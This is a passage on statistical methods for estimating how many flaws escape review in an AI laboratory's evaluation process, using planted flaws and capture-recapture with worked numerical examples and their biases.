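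Planted flaws may also be easier to find than those that survive selection. If the panel detects only 40% of surviving flaws, the 12 it found imply a total of 30, with 18 still undetected. *Tampered ML* reduced a similar problem by removing examples that were easy for some models. A laboratory could plant many flaws, discard those that its ordinary review catches, and use the rest to test a second panel. The remaining planted flaws would be more like the surviving ones, but they would still include only flaws that engineers can think of.

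Capture-recapture, the method described earlier for comparing two critics' findings, needs no planted flaws. If one critic finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The critics found 25 different flaws between them, so about five remain unseen.

As in the example with two critics, the estimate leaves out any flaws that neither reviewer can see. The two lists would be the same even if there were 1,000 more such flaws.

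Differences in how hard flaws are to find cause a similar undercount even if no flaw is invisible. Suppose there are 20 easy flaws, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 20 flaws, and about 16 appear on both lists. The method then estimates about 24 flaws when there are 40. Selection for approval may worsen this by removing easy flaws and leaving hard ones. The method can also overcount if reviewers look in different places, because their lists then overlap less. If one reviewer reads mainly code and the other mainly training data, and only five flaws appear on both lists, the estimate in the first example rises from 30 to 60.

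The laboratory can check for such errors by using both methods together. For example, it could plant 20 flaws and apply capture-recapture to those alone. If one reviewer finds 12 of them and another finds 10, with 8 in common, the formula gives an estimate of 15 instead of 20. The estimate for the real flaws is then probably too low as well, and could be much further off for flaws unlike any that the engineers planted.
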